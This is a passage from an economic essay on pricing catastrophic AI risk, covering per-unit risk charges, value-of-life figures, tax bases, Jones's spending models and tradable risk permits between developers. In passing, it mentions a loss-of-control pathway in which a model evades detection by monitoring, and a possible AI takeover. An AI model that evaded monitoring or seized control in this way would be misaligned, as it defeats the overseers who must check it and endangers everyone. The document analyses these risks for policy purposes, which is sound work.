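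Farquhar and colleagues would stop trying to quantify the benefits of research and would price only its risks. Risk experts would estimate the expected deaths from a project and convert them into money using the value of a statistical life. The laboratory would either pay that sum to a central authority or buy compulsory liability insurance at a premium that reflected the risk. Either way, the cost would appear in the grant application, and the scientists who review grants would decide, as they do now, whether the research was worth its cost. An earlier working paper, *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), suggested paying the charge to the public health and disaster agencies that would have to deal with a pandemic. The government would raise research budgets to match, so that the charge moved money from risky work to safe work without reducing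 total research.

Neither version calculates a price, but estimates from the same controversy can be used to calculate one. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports two of them. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who criticized the experiments, based theirs on records of laboratory infections. Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the experiments, argued that a laboratory with his precautions would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives Gryphon Scientific's estimates of a 0.002 to 0.1 percent yearly chance that an accident in the United States starts a pandemic, and of 4 to 80 million deaths from an escaped natural influenza virus. The table values each life at $10m and combines Fouchier's probability with Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls (2 million to 1.4 billion).

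| Estimate | Expected deaths per year | Price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, one laboratory | 2,000 to 1.4 million | $20bn to $14 trillion |
| Gryphon Scientific, all such US research | 80 to 80,000 | $0.8bn to $800bn |
| Fouchier, his own research | 0.00006 to 0.04 | $600 to $420,000 |

The first price would force any laboratory to close, while Fouchier could pay the last out of an ordinary grant. He and his critics started from the same kind of accident records, but AI assessors have no comparable records for loss of control. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the estimates are highly uncertain, but they prefer an explicit number to an implicit one because people can argue about it openly. They suggested leaving recent accidents out of the calculation so that laboratories would keep reporting them. AI regulators could do the same with the incidents that companies find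 in their own logs, but they would be ignoring some of the best evidence they have.

### Stretching a value for small risks

The $10m comes from choices about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. Multiplying it by a large risk assumes that people would pay a hundred times as much to avoid a hundred times the danger, but at some point they run out of money. A developer also imposes its risk on people who have not agreed to it, so a fairer measure than their willingness to pay may be their willingness to accept, which is the least they would take in return for bearing the risk. Unlike willingness to pay, this amount is not limited by a person's wealth.

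A hypothetical example shows how far the two can diverge. A woman expects to spend $56,000 a year for 40 years, or $2.24m in total, and values small risks of death at $10m a life. Her utility is zero if she dies and 5.46 − 1/*c* if she lives, where *c* is her lifetime spending as a multiple of $2.24m. Economists commonly use this kind of formula to express that each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

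| Risk of death | $10m times the risk | Most she would pay to avoid it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 percent | $100,000 | $96,000 | $106,000 |
| 10 percent | $1m | $690,000 | $2.2m |
| 20 percent | $2m | $1.06m | No sum is enough |

For a few risk units, the choice of measure makes no difference, and even at a 1 percent risk, simple multiplication is off by only a few percent. Above about 18 percent, she would refuse any offer. Multiplying by $3.4bn a unit therefore works for a fairly safe developer, but not at the risk levels that Christiano and the AI Futures Project consider realistic for a full-speed race. At those levels, however, no company could come close to paying the charge, so its exact size hardly matters.

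The example also treats her death as if everyone else would live on, as studies of dangerous jobs do. In an extinction her children would die too, and she would probably pay more to prevent that. According to Shulman and Thornley, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have each already recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley would extend this reasoning to death by nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.

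The size of the charge also depends on when the catastrophe would happen, because government analysts discount future costs and benefits. American agencies use annual rates between 2 and 7 percent. Discounting over ten years lowers the cost of a risk unit from $3.4bn to $2.5bn at 3 percent, and to $1.7bn at 7 percent. Discounting makes little difference to a charge on the coming year's risk, but it would matter more for delayed dangers, such as the later misuse of a stolen model.

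### How much to spend is a different question

The economist Charles Jones also values a life at $10m, but uses the figure to estimate how much society should spend on making AI safer (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, 2025). He notes that the United States, faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent from Covid-19, gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP, mostly because people cut back their own activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. At $10m a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the average output per person of $85,000. Spread over 10 or 20 years, that would justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year, if the spending could remove the whole risk.

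Spending may not work that well, so Jones builds a model. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety, and at the end of the period everyone either dies or lives on. The person should spend until the last dollar gives up as much enjoyment now as it adds in expected future life. Jones rearranges this condition into a formula:

share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

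The share of consumption worth spending to reduce extinction risk is the product of three numbers: the effectiveness of spending (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent), the risk itself, and the value of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, the share is 1.8 percent, or about $1,000 for a person who consumes $56,000 a year. Raising that spending by 1 percent, or $10, would lower the risk by one in a million, which is worth about $10 at the usual value of life.

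In the full model, the risk falls as safety spending rises, but never below a floor. Jones's main case assumes a 1 percent risk at the end of ten years. Safety work can remove at most 0.5 percentage points of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove 0.25 points. He counts only people now alive. The results range widely.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
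|---|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then draws values for the uncertain assumptions at random 10 million times. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across these runs. It is at least 1 percent in about two thirds of them and zero in the other third, where the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

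These percentages are hard to reconcile with the $10m they are based on. In the main case, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person at today's incomes, but lowers the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The March 2025 draft appears to compare ten years of spending with the enjoyment of only one year's consumption, which would understate the cost tenfold. With all ten years counted, the first dollar spent would return about 40 cents, and the best level of spending in the main case would be zero. Under Jones's other assumptions, spending would be worthwhile only if the initial risk were above about 2.4 percent. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those estimates would still support large spending, but an initial risk of 1 percent would do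 so only if safety work were more effective than he assumes.

Whatever percentage is right for safety spending, it cannot serve as the rate of a risk charge, because it depends on how much research can reduce the risk. If no research could make AI safer, the best spending under Jones's approach would be zero, but a unit of risk would still do $3.4bn of harm. Jones also takes it as given that developers will build AI, whereas a developer charged for that harm could respond by building less. He leaves policy open and ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

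### What growth could be worth

An earlier paper by the same economist, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), weighs faster growth from AI against the chance of extinction. The Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), summarising a lecture on the model, describes a planner who chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption and the probability that everyone dies. The planner maximises the probability of survival times the utility of what survivors consume.

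Suppose each year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. A planner would continue as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because 1 percent of the value of a year of life is then less than 10 percent of a year's consumption. If a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, the planner continues at first. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the multiple rises and the planner eventually stops.

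When that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, the multiple reaches ten only after income has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and by then the chance of extinction has reached one in three. The Digital Speaker's *AI* reports nearly the same figures from Jones's work, a 50-fold gain in income for a one-in-three chance of apocalypse. If extra income loses value faster, as Jones assumes in his 2025 paper, the planner stops after four and a half years, when income is up 57 percent and the accumulated risk is about 4 percent. Jones was surprised to find that if AI also reduces mortality, people might reasonably accept quite large risks, because they would be trading one danger to their lives for another.

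A charge that counts only the harm ignores one side of the trade-off, because a developer's revenue is only part of the benefit. Users keep much of the gain from cheaper goods and better medicine. A developer charged the full $34 trillion for a 1 percent risk would therefore give up projects that the planner with logarithmic utility would approve, though the planner with the steeper decline would approve very few of them. The government could charge for the risk and also pay developers for the benefits they give away, but those benefits are even harder to estimate.

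### People who do not yet exist

All the figures so far, apart from one row of Jones's results, count only the living. Longtermists, who give great weight to how the distant future goes, object that this leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. Their best-known argument has three premises: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better. If all three are true, extinction is vastly worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone but lets humanity recover.

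Counting future people can make the charge almost arbitrarily large. Jones's modest version adds one generation the size of the present one and values each newborn at twice a 40-year-old. That triples the loss and raises the charge to about $10bn a unit. Counting a trillion future people at $10m each would raise it to $10 trillion a unit, and three units would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. Discounting greatly reduces these sums. At 3 percent a year, a life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a life today. Many philosophers reject discounting lives this way, arguing that being born later doesn't make a person matter less.

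Shulman and Thornley, who want governments to do much more against catastrophe, advise longtermists not to build public policy on this argument. Many people deny that it is an overwhelming loss if future generations never exist. The argument would also justify a program that no democratic government could sustain: paying researchers not to work on slightly risky technologies, building sealed colonies underground, and cutting pensions and medical care to fund these measures.

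Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments doing far more to prevent global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400bn over ten years and lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. Even at $7m a life, discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646bn. About four fifths of it goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8m a life and a discount rate of 3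 percent, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The estimate's weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it only as a low bar, since the package would need to prevent a catastrophe in just one of every thousand worlds like ours. AI accounts for at most $10bn of the cost, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much AI developers in particular could reduce risk for a given sum. It does suggest that some precautions are cheap. The package costs $400bn for a thousand one-in-a-million reductions, or $0.4bn each, far less than the $3.4bn that a developer would owe for the same amount of risk.

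Shulman and Thornley think that longtermists would achieve little by going further than cost-benefit analysis recommends, because the best measures for protecting the distant future also save many lives now, and because measures overlap. In their example, an engineered germ has a 10 percent chance of spreading and then a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation, so the risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance cut the risk by half a percentage point, but by only a quarter of a point if a monitoring network has already halved the second. But this reasoning is about public spending. Under a charge, a longtermist value would still decide whether companies could afford to build the most powerful models at all.

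Refuges, where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and rebuild, are an exception to the overlap between present and future interests. They would save few people now alive, so the ordinary calculation justifies spending almost nothing on them. Shulman and Thornley would also count citizens' moral commitments, measured by what citizens are willing to pay to honour them. At $5 a year each, Americans would provide $1.65bn a year. They might come to offer more, because opinions on the subject change easily. In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 percent when researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when researchers told them to imagine a much better future. A regulator could add this kind of willingness to pay to the risk charge. If each American would pay $1 to spare future generations one unit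 of risk, the charge would rise by $340m, from $3.4bn to about $3.7bn.

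## How a risk charge would work, and where it fails

A government that has an estimate of each developer's risk and a price per unit of risk still has to design the tax. Faivre and Cen divide the design into several choices, including the base (the quantity the tax applies to), the taxpayer, the rate and the use of the revenue. They count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on others, but warn that any figure for its probability or expected harm is speculative. They add that the risk harms people even if the catastrophe never happens, because people fear it and spend money guarding against it. A charge equal to probability times deaths would omit that harm.

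### From assessment to payment

Developers create risk when they train a model, use it internally, release it and keep it running. A charge on release alone would be the simplest, since releases are public. But it would encourage developers to keep their most dangerous models for their own use, and it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Faivre and Cen argue that when a harm is hard to reverse, the tax should fall early in the production chain.

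A monthly charge on everything a developer does would cover all four activities. At $3.2bn a year, one unit would cost about $267m a month. But if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the model or stop others from removing its safeguards. A monthly charge on the developer's own operations could then end while the risk continued, so the government would have to charge once, at release, for all the risk the model will ever add.

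The frontier developer is the obvious taxpayer because it controls the training and most of the safeguards. Many other companies train a developer's model further to suit their own products. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on all training would push these companies towards unmodified models, even where the extra training is beneficial. Developers would probably pass part of the charge on to their customers. Higher prices reduce demand for risky models, which is one of the ways the charge is supposed to work, though critics of taxation often call passing it on a flaw.

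Suppose A has 2 units of risk left, all from the four-step pathway to loss of control described earlier, and better monitoring halves the chance of a model evading detection. Because the pathway's risk is calculated by multiplying the four steps' probabilities, A's risk falls to 1 unit and its monthly bill falls from $533m to $267m. A will pay for the monitoring if it costs less than the $3.2bn a year this saves. The assessors would have to update their estimates quickly, since a developer that had to wait a year for its discount would have less reason to adopt the monitoring.

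The 10 units that A and B may keep between them would bring in $32bn a year. Oversight would need only a small fraction of that. For 2026, Congress set aside at most $10m for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. Faivre and Cen note that fees from tobacco companies already help to pay for tobacco regulation. They also note that Congress can spend tax revenue on anything unless the law reserves it. An agency funded by the risk charge would lose income whenever developers became safer, so a flat fee would be better.

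### How A and B find the cheapest split

Each developer starts with 10 units and pays for its precautions plus the charge on the risk that remains.

| Units cut | Charge on the rest | A's total cost | B's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $32.0bn | $32.0bn | $32.0bn |
| 1 | $28.8bn | $29.0bn | $29.6bn |
| 2 | $25.6bn | $26.4bn | **$28.8bn** |
| 3 | $22.4bn | $24.2bn | $29.6bn |
| 7 | $9.6bn | $19.4bn | $48.8bn |
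| 8 | $6.4bn | **$19.2bn** | $57.6bn |
| 9 | $3.2bn | $19.4bn | $68.0bn |

A does best by cutting 8 units and B by cutting 2, so they reach the cheapest split on their own. They would still dislike the scheme, because together they would pay $48bn, including $32bn in charges, whereas equal quotas would cost them $25bn. For society as a whole, the $32bn is only a transfer, and the government could hand it back. If it gave each developer $16bn regardless of its risk, the incentives would not change, because the payment wouldn't depend on how much the developer cuts. A's net cost would be $3.2bn and B's $12.8bn, compared with $5bn and $20bn under quotas. However, the public would then receive nothing for the risk it still bears.

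### Charging for compute, data or tokens

If nobody trusts the risk estimates, the government can charge for something easier to count. Faivre and Cen advise choosing a quantity that the taxpayer can reduce. The tax then rewards whatever the taxpayer does to reduce it.

| Base | Ways to lower the bill | What the charge gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | Better safeguards, less dangerous models, more lenient assessors | Whatever the assessors get wrong |
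| Compute | More efficient algorithms, fewer experiments | Safety monitoring raises the bill |
| Parameters and data | Smaller models, less training data | Safeguards earn nothing |
| Tokens sold | Shorter answers, more work done in-house | Training and internal use go free |

A developer that runs a second model to monitor the first would pay a compute charge on both. Large developers could also avoid a tax on purchases of computing time by building their own data centres, so Faivre and Cen suggest a per-unit tax that covers a company's own use as well.

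In a proposal for a hackathon on slowing progress towards general AI, Sammet and Wale suggest taxing data. The tax would equal the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the bytes of training data and by a rate that depends on the type of data. Models below a threshold would pay nothing. As an illustration, they set the tax on ChatGPT at $1bn, about 200 times what they say a training run cost. They describe ChatGPT as having 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. A small model that detects skin cancer would owe very little.

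The proposed tax is proportional partly so that a developer cannot save money by feeding in the data in small batches. A steeper formula would also be fragile. Suppose regulators believe that a dangerous model needs a certain number of parameters, and set a prohibitive fee of $1 trillion at that size. If someone then achieves the same abilities with half as many parameters, a steeply rising fee might shrink to almost nothing. A proportional fee would still be $500bn, but that is half the original charge for the same danger.

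Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on customers' bills for tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Cloud companies would check the token count. The tax is meant to protect government revenue and living standards if AI displaces workers, so they exempt sales to other businesses and try not to discourage AI development. They rate a token tax as a low risk to innovation and a compute tax as a high one. For catastrophic risk, a compute tax is the better choice, because much of the danger arises during development, which a token tax does not cover.

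Most of the AI tax bills and plans of 2025 and 2026 also aim to raise or redistribute money, and none of the American ones that Faivre and Cen describe bases the amount owed on how dangerous a company's AI is. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would levy a one-time tax in shares on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would collect contributions from technology firms for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. A developer that doubled its safety spending would owe no less under any of these measures. The measures do show that taxing AI is politically possible, and Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, while other laws often need more votes.

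### Developers who think the danger is small

A charge can fail even if the regulator's estimates are right, because developers may not believe them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that can sell an AI product over two periods. Each user benefits, but each additional user adds to the harm everyone suffers. In the first period, the developer can release the product to everyone or test it on a limited group, and a larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer releases the product or withdraws it. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, and outcomes are evaluated using the regulator's beliefs.

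A tax charged only after harm has happened may not deter a developer who thinks the risk is lower than the regulator does. In an invented example, a product is worth $10bn to its users, and the developer charges them the full amount. If the product is dangerous, it will do $100bn of harm to other people. The regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, and the developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance. Under a tax on actual harm, the developer expects to pay $5bn and releases the product, although the regulator expects $20bn of harm. A tax levied in advance on the regulator's estimate would be $20bn whatever the developer believes. That is more than the developer would earn from the product, so the tax prevents the release.

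Even with the advance tax, an optimistic developer tests on more people than the regulator would like. Suppose a successful test shows for certain whether the product is dangerous. The developer is 95 percent sure of a clean result, so knowing is worth $9.5bn to it, while the regulator is 80 percent sure and values the knowledge at $8bn. If quadrupling the number of testers doubles the chance of learning anything, the test is 41 percent too large by the model's formula. The regulator could correct this with a surcharge on optimistic developers, but it cannot observe what a developer believes, and every developer would save money by pretending to be worried. With a single rate, very optimistic developers would test on too many people and cautious ones on too few.

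Guerreiro and colleagues propose replacing the tax with two decisions by the regulator. If the regulator expects the benefits to exceed the harm, the developer may release the product at once. Otherwise the regulator sets a maximum size for the test, looks at the results, and either approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe, because in the model every developer wants a test at least as large as the regulator allows. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the "sandboxes" in which more than 50 financial regulators let firms try products on a few customers, and Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

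The case against taxes has limits. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, shows that a tax can lead to the right final release if the regulator takes all the revenue from products it considers harmful and doesn't tax the rest. The only remaining error is the size of the test. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong size would fix that too, but it would in effect be a regulation. The 2026 version cites the economist Joshua Gans, who found that taxes set in advance can reach the best outcome in a model without hidden beliefs.

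Testing is useful only if a bad release can be reversed. In the model, an irreversible release is a special case in which the second period has no weight. A test then has no value, and the part of the tax that depended on the developer's hopes for the test disappears. The regulator only needs to choose between release and prohibition, and it can do so almost perfectly with a tax based on its own estimate. So if a test could itself set off an AI takeover, the developer's hidden optimism would be a weaker objection to a charge, but the two-stage rule would offer no safe way to learn.

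### Disasters that cannot be undone

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster happens, some of the industries using the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so in the model society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

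In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average and leaves half the industries that use the technology unable to abandon it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because a more capable technology does more damage.

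Companies that ignore part of the damage adopt too early. The tax that corrects this for each industry is:

tax = chance of disaster this year × chance of being trapped × ignored damage, summed over future years

In an industry where the yearly damage would be four times output and companies take only half of that into account, the ignored damage is twice output. With a 1 percent chance of disaster this year and a 50 percent chance of being trapped, the expected ignored damage is 1 percent of output. Adding up the future years, with damage growing by 2.6 percent a year and a discount rate of 4 percent, multiplies this by about 71, so the tax is 71 percent of output. If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year and damage grows at the same rate, the multiplier is 500 and the tax is five times output. Nobody would pay that, so the tax would amount to a temporary ban. It would eventually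 fall to zero if society learned about the danger faster than the technology improved.

Acemoglu and Lensman also show that when every industry pays the same tax rate, companies adopt the technology later but still in an order that depends on their own expected losses. A social media platform that profits from AI disinformation might be among the first, even if it did more damage to society than most. A charge on compute or tokens has the same problem, which a charge on risk would avoid if the risk were well estimated. If regulators cannot vary the tax, they can bar the most dangerous uses until the technology has proved fairly safe. Acemoglu and Lensman find that combining this restriction with a uniform tax works better than either alone.

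Acemoglu and Lensman leave out taxes on damage that has already happened, partly because companies may not believe that the government would collect them. After a disaster, every company that could stop using the technology would already have done so, and the tax would no longer change anyone's choice. This favours charging in advance. However, the model assumes that wider use does not make a disaster more likely and that people can weigh a disaster's damage against output at a constant rate, and both assumptions fit extinction badly.

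### The first company to reach a new ability

A reader of Sammet and Wale's proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that AI risk does not accumulate the way car exhaust does. A thousand cars do a thousand times as much harm as one, but the first company to train a model with a new ability may add much more risk than those that match it later. Once GPT-5 exists, taxing another company for training something like ChatGPT does little to reduce the risk of extinction.

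The reader suggested tying the levy to the state of the art. Only models with, say, at least 30 percent as many parameters as the leading model would pay, in proportion to the number of parameters above that threshold. If the leader had 1 trillion parameters, the threshold would be 300 billion, so a new model with 1.3 trillion would pay for 1 trillion of them, and one with 400 billion would pay for 100 billion.

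Under a charge on estimated risk, assessors could directly estimate how much each company adds to existing risk. This is difficult when two companies, A and B, are both about to reach an ability that creates 8 units of risk. If A gets there first, it can truthfully say that B would have done so a month later, and B can say that A had already created the risk. Each then appears to have added almost nothing, even though the 8 units are real. The regulator could charge whichever company arrives first for all 8 units. The loser of a close race would then avoid a bill of $25.6bn a year by luck, but developers would have less reason to race.

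The same reader doubted that taxes suit an industry in which perhaps fewer than five companies could win the race to general AI, and preferred to require an international body's permission for the most powerful models. With so few companies, a regulator could examine each one's costs and set individual limits. But the charge saved $9bn in an example with only two developers, without relying on what they said about their costs. A government could also combine the two approaches by requiring a licence for the most dangerous models and charging for the risk that licensed models still create.

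### Paying the charge and racing on

The objection that firms will pay a tax and carry on is stronger in a race than for ordinary pollution. Suppose skipping a round of safety tests would add 20 units to A's risk for a year and raise its chance of winning a $1 trillion market by 10 percentage points. The charge would be $64bn and the expected gain $100bn, so A would skip the tests. But if A lost, B would win and customers would get much the same product, so most of A's gain would come at B's expense. Everyone would run 20 units of extra risk for very little benefit.

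A higher price would solve this case, since A would run the tests if a unit cost more than $5bn. But the regulator would have to guess what winning is worth to each company, and in a takeoff it might not learn that the price was too low until after a catastrophe. Faivre and Cen describe graduated taxes, whose rate rises in steps as the base grows. A risk charge could rise steeply in the same way, or the government could set a ceiling on risk that no developer could pay to exceed. Below the ceiling, developers could still choose the cheapest way to cut their risk.

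### Moving abroad

Developers might also move to a country that doesn't charge, or rent computing power there. Another reader of Sammet and Wale's proposal pointed out that carbon taxes have never become global because countries haven't cooperated. A factory that moves abroad takes its smoke with it, but an AI developer that moves abroad could still cause extinction everywhere. If B moved to a country without a charge and dropped its precautions, its risk would rise from 8 units to 10. The home country would then face 12 units of risk but collect money only for A's 2.

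One answer is to charge developers according to where their customers are. Irwin and colleagues would collect their token tax where people use a model, regardless of where it runs. A government could similarly make developers pay for the risk of their worldwide operations as a condition of selling in its market. This would work only while access to the market was worth more than the charge, and a developer close to a takeoff might give up a year of sales.

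A second answer relies on hardware, because a few rich countries hold most of the advanced chips. If those countries agreed on a charge, developers would have few places to go. Sammet and Wale propose an international body modelled on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Without such an agreement, a country can charge a developer little more than the cost of leaving.

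## How tradable risk permits would work

Tradable permits fix the total risk that developers may create and let the price vary, unlike a risk charge, which fixes only the price. A developer that wants to create more risk than its permits allow must buy extra permits from another developer.

### Building the market

The government first defines what a permit covers, which in the example of developers A and B is one risk unit during a particular year. In carbon markets, regulators add up a year's emissions and collect the permits afterwards. That would work poorly for catastrophic risk, because a developer might discover in December that nobody has permits left to sell, after the world has already been exposed to the risk. It would be safer to make developers hold enough permits before they start a training run or release a model.

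The government then sets the cap, which is 10 permits a year in the example. A fourth company must buy its permits from the other three, so its arrival doesn't raise the total risk as it did under the AI Futures Project's monthly ceiling. Some tradable schemes don't limit the total risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes credit programmes, in which companies earn credits by staying below a baseline and sell them to companies above it. Every new company can earn credits, so the total risk can grow as companies join.

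The government can auction the permits or give them away. At an auction, A would buy 2 and B would buy 8, and together they would pay $32bn, as they would under the charge. Many carbon markets give permits away, at least in part, so that companies don't move abroad to escape the cost. Bornstein and Bedi set out the two usual formulas:

grandfathering: permits = reduction factor × past emissions

benchmarking: permits = output × benchmark × assistance factor

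Grandfathering rewards companies for the risk they created in the past. With a reduction factor of one half, each extra unit of risk a developer creates in the baseline year earns it half a permit, worth $1.6bn, in every year the scheme runs. A developer that expects the scheme would therefore have a reason to delay precautions.

Benchmarking rewards efficiency because a steelmaker's permits depend on how much steel it makes and how much carbon dioxide a good steelworks emits per tonne. The assistance factor lets the government favour or punish particular companies. But the number of permits grows with output, so it has no fixed limit. If developers received one risk permit for every $10bn of sales, A and B would get 10 between them on sales of $50bn each, and 20 if both doubled. To keep to a risk budget, the government would have to shrink the benchmark as fast as the industry grew.

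Assessors estimate each developer's risk, and the developer surrenders enough permits to cover it, which the government then cancels. Christoph would enforce his compute permits with random audits and escalating penalties, so that complying costs less than cheating. If auditors catch one hidden training run in four, the penalty must exceed $12.8bn to deter a developer that would save $3.2bn by hiding a unit of risk. A fine also sets a ceiling on the permit price, since no developer would pay more for a permit than the fine for lacking one. A government that wants the cap to hold therefore also needs the power to stop a developer's work.

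The regulator must also decide whether developers may save permits for later years. Saving is fairly harmless in a carbon market, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same damage whenever it is emitted. The timing matters more with AI risk. If A and B each saved 2 permits a year for five years, they could create 30 units of risk in the sixth year. The six-year total would be the same, but everyone alive in the sixth year would face three times the danger that the annual budget was meant to allow. Saving would also tend to move risk into the late months of a takeoff, which the AI Futures Project thinks are probably less safe than the early ones. However, it gives developers a reason to take precautions early. Borrowing next year's permits is harder to defend, because a developer that goes bankrupt or causes the catastrophe never returns them.

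### The trade between A and B

Suppose the government gives A and B 5 permits each. Both start with 10 units of risk, so without trade each must cut 5. For each permit A sells to B, B can cut one unit less and A must cut one unit more.

| Permit that A sells | What B saves on precautions | What A spends on precautions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $7.2bn | $2.2bn | $5.0bn |
| Second | $5.6bn | $2.6bn | $3.0bn |
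| Third | $4.0bn | $3.0bn | $1.0bn |
| Fourth | $2.4bn | $3.4bn | −$1.0bn |

A and B stop trading after three permits. A then has 2 units of risk and 2 permits, and B has 8 of each, so total risk stays at the cap of 10. The gains from trading total $9bn, which is the full saving over equal quotas.

At $3.2bn a permit, B pays A $9.6bn. A spends $12.8bn on precautions, so its net cost is $3.2bn. B spends $3.2bn on precautions, so its net cost, including the payment to A, is $12.8bn. These are the same net costs as under a charge whose revenue the government returns in equal shares. If the government had given B all 10 permits, B would have sold 2 to A. Each would have ended up with the same amount of risk as before, and only the payments between them would have changed.

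In a market with many traders, competition would move the price to $3.2bn a permit. At $2bn, A would cut 5 units and B 1.25, so together they would want 13.75 permits and would bid the price up. At $4bn they would want only 7.5, and the price would fall. With two traders, the price depends on bargaining. Any price between $2.6bn and $5.6bn a permit would leave both better off than not trading, but either might hold out for a better price and lose the trade. Four or five frontier developers would face the same problem to a lesser degree.

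### Trading in probabilities

*Risk Contracts*, a blog post from about 2016 whose author called it a crackpot idea, proposed giving everyone a small budget of extinction risk. People would subtract from their budget the probability that each of their actions would destroy the world, and could sell what they didn't need. The author suggested a budget of 10<sup>-15</sup> for each person alive, which comes to about 7.5 risk units, or 7.5 in a million, for all of humanity.

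Anyone who built an AI would have to give it part of their own risk budget, and an AI that built another AI would have to do the same. Suppose each AI passes half its budget to the next, and each unit of safety work halves the risk. The first AI then needs one unit of work, the second needs two, and ten generations need 55 altogether. The total work grows roughly with the square of the number of generations, which would discourage long chains of self-improvement.

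A reader replied that risks as small as one in a trillion would be very hard to measure. The author answered that upper bounds are enough, and that AI developers could calculate how many safeguards they need just as engineers use a component's reliability to calculate how many spares a rocket needs. Another reader thought that any honest upper bound on the risk of destroying the world would come mostly from unforeseen causes. He cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 although its celebrated models had estimated that its risk was low. He argued that charging people for the risk in a model leads them to take less of that risk but often more of the risk the model omits.

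I think this objection is right, and trade makes it worse.

Suppose half of every cut A reports isn't real, because its new monitoring works in tests but fails elsewhere. Under equal quotas, A reports 5 cuts, of which 2.5 are real, and the true total is 12.5 units. With trade, A reports 8 cuts, of which 4 are real, and the true total rises to 14. The developer with the cheapest precautions sells the most permits, and its precautions may be cheap because they don't work. Factory pollution permits avoid this problem when a meter on the chimney measures emissions directly.

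*Risk Contracts* includes a rule to guard against untrustworthy buyers. Before a sale, the seller must use permits from its own budget to cover the chance that the buyer will break the contract, and a breach counts as the end of the world. If seller A saw a 1 in 1,000 chance that buyer B would break the contract, A would have to give up 1,000 permits to sell B three. In a market with only 10 permits, no trade would take place.

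Risks also don't add up as tonnes do. If A and B are independent, their combined risk is one minus the chance that both avoid catastrophe:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − A's risk) × (1 − B's risk)

For A's 2 units and B's 8, this gives 9.999984 units, which is negligibly different from the 10 given by simple addition. Simple addition becomes inaccurate when risks are high. A reader of *Risk Contracts* gave the example of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, in which the player spins the cylinder before each shot. Under simple addition, seven shots would use up 7/6 of a full budget, or 117 percent, although the chance of dying is 72 percent. A player who declared the seven shots a single event would use up only 72 percent of the budget.

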